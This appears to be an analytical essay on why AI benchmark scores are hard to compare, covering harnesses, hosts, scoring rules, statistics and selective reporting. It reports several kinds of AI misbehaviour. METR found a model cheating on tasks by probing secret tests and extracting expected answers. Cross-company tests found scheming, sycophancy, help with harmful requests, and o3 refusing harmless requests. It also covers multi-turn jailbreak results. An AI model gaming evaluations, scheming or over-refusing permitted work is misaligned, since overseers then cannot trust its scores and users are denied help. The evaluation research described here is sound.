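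Models also ranked differently in conversations than on single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high attack success rate with single prompts but the lowest rate in conversations, at about 8%. A developer that improved only its single-message score could fall behind on attacks by persistent users. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits from alarming results, though that wouldn't explain why some models did better in conversations.

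Gray Swan's tracker uses both kinds of attack to test 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests models for weaknesses, published its own leaderboard in July 2026, but a ranking from one month can't show whether the developers near the bottom later improved.

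These differences are all between developers at one time, so they can't show that a leaderboard made any model safer. The evidence for misuse safeguards is weaker than for prompt injection, where at least one comparison covers successive models from two developers on the same attacks. The differences could still help a buyer choose a model, provided that a separate measure shows how often each one refuses legitimate chemistry questions.

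### Hallucination and the reward for guessing

Two well-known hallucination tests measure different things. The company Vectara gives a model a document to summarise and counts how often the summary contains claims the document doesn't support. The model needs no knowledge of its own, and it could make almost no errors by copying out two sentences. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions with no document supplied. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero.

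A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Training it to stay close to a supplied text should improve its Vectara score, but wouldn't teach it to recognise gaps in its knowledge. Vectara's test is more relevant to the email assistant, whose main job is to summarise messages accurately. Recognising gaps in knowledge matters more for a model that answers medical or legal questions from memory.

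The rule that declining costs nothing answers a problem that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn zero. A model that always guesses will then outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and developers who select models by such scores will select for guessing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $\lambda$ points, a guess earns on average

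$$p - \lambda(1-p).$$

Guessing beats declining when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| Chance of being right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

If a test doesn't penalize errors, a model should answer even when its answer is very unlikely to be right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and with three points, only when it is at least 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose that a test state the penalty in its instructions, so that the confidence required to answer is clear. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong dose can kill and a bad film suggestion only wastes an evening.

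The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose North's assistant answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong, while South's gets 36 right and 14 wrong and declines the other 50. North leads on accuracy, by 40% to 36%. If each wrong answer loses a point, North scores −20 and South scores 22. If customers saw only the accuracy figure, North would gain nothing by having its assistant decline the 60 questions it got wrong.

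Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh all the others. For example, a developer might care equally about ten tests, nine of which count only right answers while the tenth also takes a point off for each error. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then earn an average of 2.7 points across the nine and lose 0.4 on the tenth, so a model that guesses would still score better overall than one that declines to answer. Even if AA-Omniscience measures hallucination very well, it could therefore have little influence on how developers train their models.

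Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that Claude models declined up to 70% of questions when they were unsure of the answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and hallucinated much more. This shows that training can change the balance between guessing and declining. The two companies published their results before Kalai and colleagues' paper and the launch of AA-Omniscience, so the new scoring can't explain the difference.

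Declining also has a drawback that a penalty for errors doesn't capture. A model that declined every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, higher than any model with more wrong answers than right ones. A developer could therefore raise a poor score easily by making its model decline more often, just as it could lower an attack success rate by making an assistant refuse more requests. In the example above, North could retrain its assistant to decline everything and raise its score from −20 to 0, but the assistant would lose all 40 right answers.

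Showing that abstention scoring reduced hallucination would require testing a developer's models from before and after it adopted the score on the same questions, and counting right answers, errors and abstentions separately. If North's next assistant got 40 right and 20 wrong and declined 40, it would be declining many questions it would otherwise have got wrong. If it got 15 right and 10 wrong and declined 75, it would make even fewer errors and still score better than before, but it would be much less useful.

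## How far a score moves when the same model is tested differently

Suppose North measures an attack success rate of 4% for its assistant, and an outside laboratory tests the same version and gets 9%. Because the model is the same, the difference must come from how the two organisations tested it or from chance. Re-runs like this are the most direct evidence on comparability because they rule out real progress as an explanation.

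*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Few results were reported by more than one organisation, so these cases are a small and probably unusual share of the collection.

The most useful re-runs change one part of the test at a time. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports several, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the largest difference in score.

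| What changed | Model and test | Scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, at low reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 17.5% and 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Reasoning effort, in the standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 17.5% to 62.7% | 45.2 |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6, GPQA Diamond | Below 40% to about 80% | About 40 or more |
| Programming interface | A MiniMax model, tau-bench | Difference only | 23 |
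| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Difference only | Up to 15 |
| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Difference only | Up to 11 |
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% | 6 |

The order of the rows is rough, because each row shows a large difference that somebody happened to find on one test. With a different model or benchmark, two neighbouring rows could easily swap places.

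### What the model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

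OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on its semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. (Memory is usually part of a scaffold, so these are really two scaffolds, although ARC Prize calls both of them harnesses.)

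| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores that ARC Prize puts first, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is nearly as large when both run at maximum effort. Changing the effort setting moves the score a great deal in the standard harness, but by at most 3.2 points in the adapter. Readers therefore can't correct a published score for the harness by adding a fixed number, because the right number depends on the effort setting and probably also on the model.

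Astra also did worse in the standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but one guess is that a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in the notes, which this harness keeps.

Confusing the two columns makes progress look much faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. Astra beat Sol by about 55 points on that harness, and the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

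### Who hosts the model

Anyone can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so the same model is often available from a dozen companies. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best hosts and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which took the figures from Epoch AI's chart.

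Some of these hosts refused requests because they had received too many, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised, so a low score didn't necessarily mean that a host was running a worse copy of the model. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed. If these failures explain the whole drop from 80% to 40%, half of the model's answers were missing or unusable.

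Epoch AI chose this rule to show how hosting problems can affect scores, and it nearly always clears the errors before publishing its ordinary results. But a less careful evaluator might not notice them. Amazon's service, reached through OpenRouter, never received the instruction that sets gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. An evaluator who used only that route could conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help.

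Hosts had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for anyone who wants results quickly, because the first independent scores for a new model tend to come out when hosting is least reliable.

Scores can also depend on the interface through which the test software sends requests to the model. On tau-bench, where a second language model plays the user, the AI developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both figures are developers' claims about their own products, though the suggested cause in each case, that the older interface supports fewer of the model's features, is an ordinary one.

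### Scaffold, prompt and wording

On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the best score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. If two developers tested equally good models with different scaffolds, their reported scores could therefore differ by more than the best score rose in those six months.

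Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. A good scaffold may make up for some of a weak model's shortcomings, for example by reminding it to run the tests before finishing. The gap between a strong model's score and a weak model's score then depends on which scaffold is used, even if both models use the same one.

Prompt and temperature had much less effect on a simple test. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Four public code libraries for running GPQA Diamond used different prompts and had default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Some prompts asked the model to think step by step, while one asked only for the letter of the answer. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

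GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so six points is about 12 questions. Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant and saw about as much variation when it repeated a run without changing anything. It also found that developers' own scores on the test matched independent runs. Current reasoning models' scores on simple question-and-answer tests may therefore be fairly comparable even when the prompts don't match exactly.

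Rewording the questions is a harsher test. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks five times. They kept the answer options in the same order and gave the new versions to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed relatively stable.

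The stable ranking is only partly reassuring, because the models' average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24%, about what guessing would achieve, to 87%. Rewording the questions is unlikely to put the worst models ahead of the best, so the ranking of all 34 could stay mostly the same even if the top three changed places. Most of the models were also older open ones, which may have depended more on familiar wording than current models do.

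### What counts as a success

Evaluators can also get different scores from a single set of runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's software ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer.

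METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do properly. But this underrates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, although it seems like a fair compromise.

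METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models partly from the long-term trend and partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the third-party test relied to some extent on first-party results.

The first confidence interval ends at 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates. It covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and runs, but not the uncertainty about whether the rule for cheating is right.

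Time horizons also depend on how METR handles the human testers' results. It bases each task's length on the average time of the testers who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. An error that stretches every model's horizon by a similar proportion mostly cancels out of the trend. Differences in how cheating is treated won't cancel out in the same way, because some models cheat much more than others.

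Scores on longer tasks also depend on whether the test gives partial credit. Suppose an email assistant has to find an invoice, check the amount, fill in a form, attach the invoice and send the email. If it completes the first four steps every time but never sends the email, it scores 80% if each step earns equal credit and zero if only finished tasks count.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If these are shares of jobs finished, a user could expect Astra to leave about 27 in 100 unfinished. If they are averages of partial credit, Astra could have finished anywhere from none of the jobs to 72.6% of them. Both scoring rules can be useful, and partial credit measures progress on jobs that no model can finish yet. But a score under one rule can't be compared with a score under the other.

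### Missing tasks and new versions

OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of problems with the infrastructure. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, an invented figure that gives a score of 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is

$$\frac{334}{500} = 66.8\%,$$

and if it would have solved them all, the score is

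$$\frac{334 + 23}{500} = 71.4\%.$$

The published 70.0% is a good estimate if the missing tasks are about as hard as the rest. But the possible scores on all 500 tasks extend further below 70.0% than above it, and tasks that are difficult to run might also be difficult to solve, since large or unusual projects could cause both problems. A rival model that ran all 500 and scored 69% may be slightly better or slightly worse. The cleanest comparison uses only the 477 tasks that both models attempted.

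A new version of a benchmark can move a model's score even more. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI replaced SWE-bench with the Verified subset. A model's average on an index of many tests can also change when the index replaces a test, even if the model's score on each test stays the same. If an index of ten tests drops one on which a model scores 95 and adds one on which it scores 25, the model's average falls by 7 points.

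Artificial Analysis's index had reached version 5.0.1 by November 2026, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Even within one version, the leader depended on the settings. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led at its maximum reasoning effort, but at a lower setting it tied with its main rivals at 62.

METR has changed its tasks too. In November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR badly needed longer tasks because it could establish so little about Sol with the old ones. But to continue a trend from the old tasks to the new ones, someone has to run some old models on the new tasks.

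### Several attempts at each task

Evaluators often let a model try each task several times, and they combine the attempts in different ways. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each two-choice question correctly. If it makes five independent attempts per question, its score depends on how the evaluator combines them.

| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five attempts | 60% |
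| The answer given most often | 68% |
| Correct if any attempt is correct | 99% |

Averaging the scores from repeated attempts reduces noise without favouring the model. Taking the most common answer raises the score when the model is right more often than wrong, and users willing to pay for five answers could do the same. Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds makes sense only if there is a way to pick out the right answer, as a program's tests sometimes can.

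Developers have changed their testing rules between releases. The online essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for o1 on AIME, a mathematics contest, but used only 8 for o3. It also argues that only two models, both from Anthropic, have comparable scores in the table of SWE-bench Verified results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

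On attack tests, extra attempts count against the model. By the formula from the email example, a 2.5% success rate per attack becomes, over 15 independent attacks,

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{15} = 31.6\%.$$

A developer could report that 2.5% of single attacks succeed, while an outside tester who allows 15 attempts per task reports 31.6% for the same model, and both could be right. The second figure assumes that attempts succeed independently. In practice it would probably be lower, because repeated attacks tend to succeed on the same few tasks. Claude Opus 5's results on Gray Swan's test fit this pattern. Its single-attempt rate of 0.2% would imply about 3% within 15 independent attempts, but the published figure is 2.0%.

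An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, so the tester needs to report the number of attempts and how the attacker chose each new one.

### How much is chance

Even if two testers agree on every setting, a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks its designers could have written. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

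A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. When two models each score around 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the errors combine, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 5 points.

Two models usually take the same tasks, which makes their scores easier to compare. If a test happens to include many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the tasks where the models disagree. If North's assistant completes 410 of 500 tasks and South's completes 390, the 20-task difference comes entirely from tasks that only one of them completed.

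| | South completes the job | South fails |
|---|---|---|
| North completes the job | 375 | 35 |
| North fails | 15 | 75 |

North leads by 4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of about 5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. In the paired calculation, $b$ is the share of jobs that only North completes and $c$ the share that only South completes:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

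Here $b$ is 0.07 and $c$ is 0.03, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a margin of about 2.7, so a 4-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing reduces the margin more when the models agree more often. If they had disagreed on 150 jobs instead of 50, with the same two totals, the margin would be 4.8 points, almost as large as without pairing.

Pairing requires the result for every task, which a single published percentage doesn't include. Both formulas also treat tasks as independent. If 50 of the jobs use the same mailbox, a model that can't read that mailbox will fail all of them, so the true margin is wider than either formula gives.

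These calculations don't account for the effects of setup. A developer can run a test with 50,000 tasks and report a margin of error of a third of a point, but a different scaffold could still move the score by 11 points.

### A common setup or each model at its best

Developers sometimes object that a common setup handicaps their models, as OpenAI does about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and it keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model in a condition its users seldom meet. OpenAI therefore recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use the same settings as its products.

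This argument has some merit. OpenAI's settings weren't designed for these puzzles, and any customer can use them. Astra's higher score also didn't come from using more computing. The Provider Adapter run cost less than the standard one at every effort level, including maximum effort, where it cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

I worry that developers will look for such settings mainly when a score seems too low, as OpenAI did with Sol's. They have much less reason to investigate a setting that makes their model look too good. If every company searches only for settings that lower its scores, published scores will rise with the number of engineers assigned to the search. Epoch AI similarly warns that customising the setup for each model invites developers to keep adjusting it until the benchmark score improves, which brings back the problem of training on the test.

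Even a common setup involves choices that will suit some models better than others. Epoch AI describes running its own tests with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and each model's default temperature, which differs between models. It has also used OpenAI's older interface, which OpenAI advises against.

Testing models with a common setup shows which does better under one stated set of conditions, so it is the right choice for tracking progress across developers or for attributing a gain to the model itself. Testing a model with its best setup shows how much it can do with the support its developer has built. Anyone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs that second result, because a poorly built harness could make a dangerous model look harmless. Buyers usually need something closer to the second result too, but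 for the product with its ordinary settings, at a price they would pay.

For the email test, I think South should be able to use its mail filter and its own prompt if every customer gets them. The university group would still set the tasks, the attacker's number of attempts and the grading, since a developer that chose those could make the test easier for itself. A second run with standard mailbox tools and no filter would show how much of South's resistance comes from the model.

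ARC Prize has adopted a similar approach and now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8%, but its 99.9% should be compared only with other models' scores in the Provider Adapter.

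## What developers report, what they omit, and attempts to standardise reporting

ARC Prize could label Astra's two results because it had run both harnesses itself. Most readers have only what a developer chooses to publish. They can't compare two assistants whose developers report different tests, or judge a score published without the settings behind it.

### Safety results are mostly missing

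For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI recorded which benchmark results seven developers had published for one well-known model each. It looked for results on nine capability benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, and nine benchmarks for safety or "responsible AI". The second group includes BBQ, which tests for social bias; StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks; and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

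| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Safety and responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

In total, developers reported 36 of a possible 63 capability results and 5 of a possible 63 safety results. Stanford HAI writes that almost all frontier developers report the capability benchmarks, which slightly overstates the case given the last three rows. But the gap is large for the four models with the most capability results, which have 30 of 36 possible capability results and 4 of 36 possible safety results.

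A developer with an empty cell may still have tested its model for safety. Stanford HAI points out that the companies run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish results on tests that others also use. The count also depends on which nine benchmarks are chosen and how strictly reported results must match them. A developer that reports results on a revised version of SimpleQA might still get an empty cell. The list also omits Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, although several developers' system cards cite the company's work.

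The models in the table date from 2025, and system cards from 2026 have only partly closed the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each reported different prompt injection tests, and Google reported none for Gemini 3. Buyers can now compare many more models on safety than they could a year ago, but mainly because outsiders such as Gray Swan run the tests.

This is partly because some of these qualities are hard to measure in a general way. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis. But difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason, because resistance to jailbreaks is less affected by this problem, and Stanford HAI finds that developers also differ widely in whether and how they report it.

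Disclosure also hasn't improved steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their models, and its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Changes in which companies the index covers can affect the average, but the fall doesn't support the idea that reporting will improve on its own.

### How a free choice of tests flatters everyone

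Suppose nine tests of email assistants exist, and North and South are equally good, so each is equally likely to win any one of them. If a buyer names three tests in advance, North will lead on all three one time in eight. If North can run all nine and publish any three, it needs only three wins somewhere. With a chance $p$ of winning each test, the probability of that is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{9}{j}p^j(1-p)^{9-j}.$$

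| North's chance of winning each test | Leads on three tests named in advance | Can find three tests of the nine on which it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 91% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

A developer whose assistant loses 70% of the time can therefore still advertise three wins more often than not. South can advertise wins on three other tests, and every number in both announcements will be true. This is the same selection effect as testing many private variants of a model and publishing the best, except that the developer selects among tests.

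The calculation assumes that results on different tests are independent. If all nine ranked the products the same way, North would gain nothing by choosing freely among them. Capability benchmarks agree more closely in their rankings than safety benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do better on TruthfulQA and worse on sycophancy, so developers of large and small models could each easily pick a safety test on which their own model does well.

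In theory, buyers could undo all this by treating a missing figure as a bad sign. Say five assistants have attack success rates of 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, and buyers assume that any assistant without a published figure is average, at 10%. The developers of the two best assistants then gain by publishing. Buyers notice, and now assume that an assistant without a published figure is at 14%, the average of the remaining three, so the developer of the one at 10% publishes too. This continues until only the developer of the worst assistant has a reason to withhold its figure.

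Buyers can't treat a missing figure as a sign of a bad result if they can't tell whether the figure exists. A blank in the AI Index tables could mean a bad result, a saturated test that the developer dropped for good reasons, or a test that the developer never ran. As long as buyers can't tell these apart, developers lose little by staying silent. The tables are therefore consistent with selective reporting, but they would look much the same if developers just had different reporting habits.

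A developer could remove the doubt by announcing which tests it will report before it has the results. Evaluation Cards, a format Reuel and colleagues created for recording how a model was tested, include a field for a link to such a plan. They found that field empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

### Borrowed scores

Developers also choose how to report the scores of competing models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports of open-weight language models, drawn from the 64 eligible reports linked in a widely used software library. For only 8 of the 40 reports had developers re-run the comparison models under one setup. For another 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

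When developers copy a rival model's score instead of re-running the model, the score reflects the setup used in the original test. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold can move a model's score by more than ten points, so a new model's lead over a copied score could come entirely from the scaffold. Türkoğlu asks developers to re-run rival models under one setup and to say which scores they copied. Re-running is sometimes impossible because the rival model may no longer be available, but marking copied scores takes almost no effort.

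The reports also make it hard to trace gains to their causes. They contained 73 claims that a new feature of the architecture or training was an advance. For 19 claims, the developers had compared models with and without the feature while holding size and data fixed. For 20 they had changed other things at the same time, and for 34 they gave no comparison. Only one report in 40 disclosed all three of the mix of training data, the amount of data and the computing power used. Outsiders need information about the data to look for contamination, and about the computing power to test whether a newer model is better than an older one trained with the same amount, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

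The study has weaknesses. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation existed, but no human has checked the coding. The first two models did agree well on re-running, copying and third-party evaluation. Only 12 of the reports date from 2025 or later, and the sample covers only open-weight models. On the other hand, Türkoğlu had to leave out 80 model architectures because their documentation linked to no paper, and those are probably the worst documented.

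### Missing settings

Even when two organisations report results on the same test, readers often can't find out how they ran it. By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected 5,079 results for 401 models, from eight organisations, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. In 98% of these results, the temperature or the limit on answer length was missing, and both are needed to repeat the test exactly.

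Developers aren't mainly to blame in this case, since third parties produced all the results for 383 of the 401 models. Across the whole collection, though, developers disclosed less than third parties. In 180 cases where both reported the same model on the same benchmark, third parties supplied about 17% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The zero may partly reflect how the collection is compiled, because it gathers many results automatically and might miss a setting that a developer mentions somewhere in a long system card.

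Missing settings don't necessarily make a score wrong. Of the 401 models, 166 had MMLU-Pro results from more than one organisation, and only six showed a gap above the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues use. One of the six was Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

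Gaps in reporting matter more for agents because the setup has a bigger effect on their results. Reuel and colleagues checked results on agent benchmarks for two further details, the evaluation plan and the limits on what the agent could do, and found that both were missing every time. Developers were also the only source for about 15% of agent benchmark results, the highest share of any category, compared with less than 1% for safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety fits the AI Index tables, since developers can't be the only source of results they don't publish.

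### What a common harness or a reporting standard can fix

The most direct way to remove differences in setup is for everyone to use the same software. HELM, a project at Stanford University, runs many models through the same code on the same tasks. OLMES, the benchmark collection that Haupt and colleagues used to measure improvability, also fixes details such as how to lay out each question and how to read the model's answer. Developers who use the same software can't get different scores merely because they worded the questions differently.

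A common harness doesn't address contamination or practice with the format, and it may handicap a model that needs different settings, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3. It also doesn't guarantee a complete record. Reuel and colleagues print the entry for a HELM run of GPT-4o, which lists both the HELM version and the company hosting the model as "unknown". Epoch AI's tests showed that the choice of host alone can halve a score.

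An Evaluation Card is a standard format for reporting scores. It first identifies what a score refers to. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" could mean several things, so the card lists five levels of detail: the family of related tests, the wider suite if there is one, the particular benchmark, the subset of questions, and the scoring rule. It then shows which settings are missing, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether other people got a different score. The designers deliberately give no grades, and they accept incomplete entries because they think a long compulsory form would discourage people from taking part.

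STREAM is a narrower standard for what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, where readers especially need to know why a result supports a claim of safety. The International Network's guidance and NIST's work on automated benchmarks cover how to choose and run a test as well as what to report.

None of these standards requires a developer to run a particular test, so a developer could document its favourable results perfectly and omit the rest. Reuel and colleagues also worry that companies will present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation. A thorough description of a bad test is still useful if people read it, because it lets them see that the test is bad.

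### Tests that outsiders run

Third-party testing takes the choice of tests away from the developer. For example, the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, they ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access and gave OpenAI the findings before the model was public. Such testing can catch problems before they affect customers, but it needs the developer's cooperation, and a short testing period limits how thoroughly anyone can attack a model.

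Outsiders can test a released model without asking permission, but their coverage also has gaps. According to Stanford HAI, the best-known independent platforms concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and multimodal tasks. Independent testers also seldom check each other's results or the developers'. In the Evaluation Cards collection, 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. A third-party result is therefore usually the only public figure for that model and benchmark, and nobody knows whether a second laboratory would have got the same result.

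### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, the two companies each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both used the ordinary programming interfaces, with some outside safety filters relaxed so they wouldn't interfere. Each company also tested its own models for comparison, and both published their findings on the same day in August.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
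|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main method | Prepared prompts and attack conversations | A Claude-based agent that improvised long conversations, with Claude as the judge |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, sabotage |

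OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, slightly ahead of o3. They looked weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In the hallucination tests, they often declined to answer where OpenAI's models guessed. In the scheming tests, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, so neither company's models were better overall. Turning on a model's reasoning didn't always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse with it.

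In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, although o4-mini did worse on several measures, including help with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks, much more readily. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. However, o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

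Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison, and they explained why. OpenAI had built its test of conflicting instructions by having people search for weaknesses in its own models, then replayed the same conversations to Claude. Claude could be expected to do better on attacks designed for another company's models. The same bias made Gemini 3 Pro look stronger on attacks selected for beating older models.

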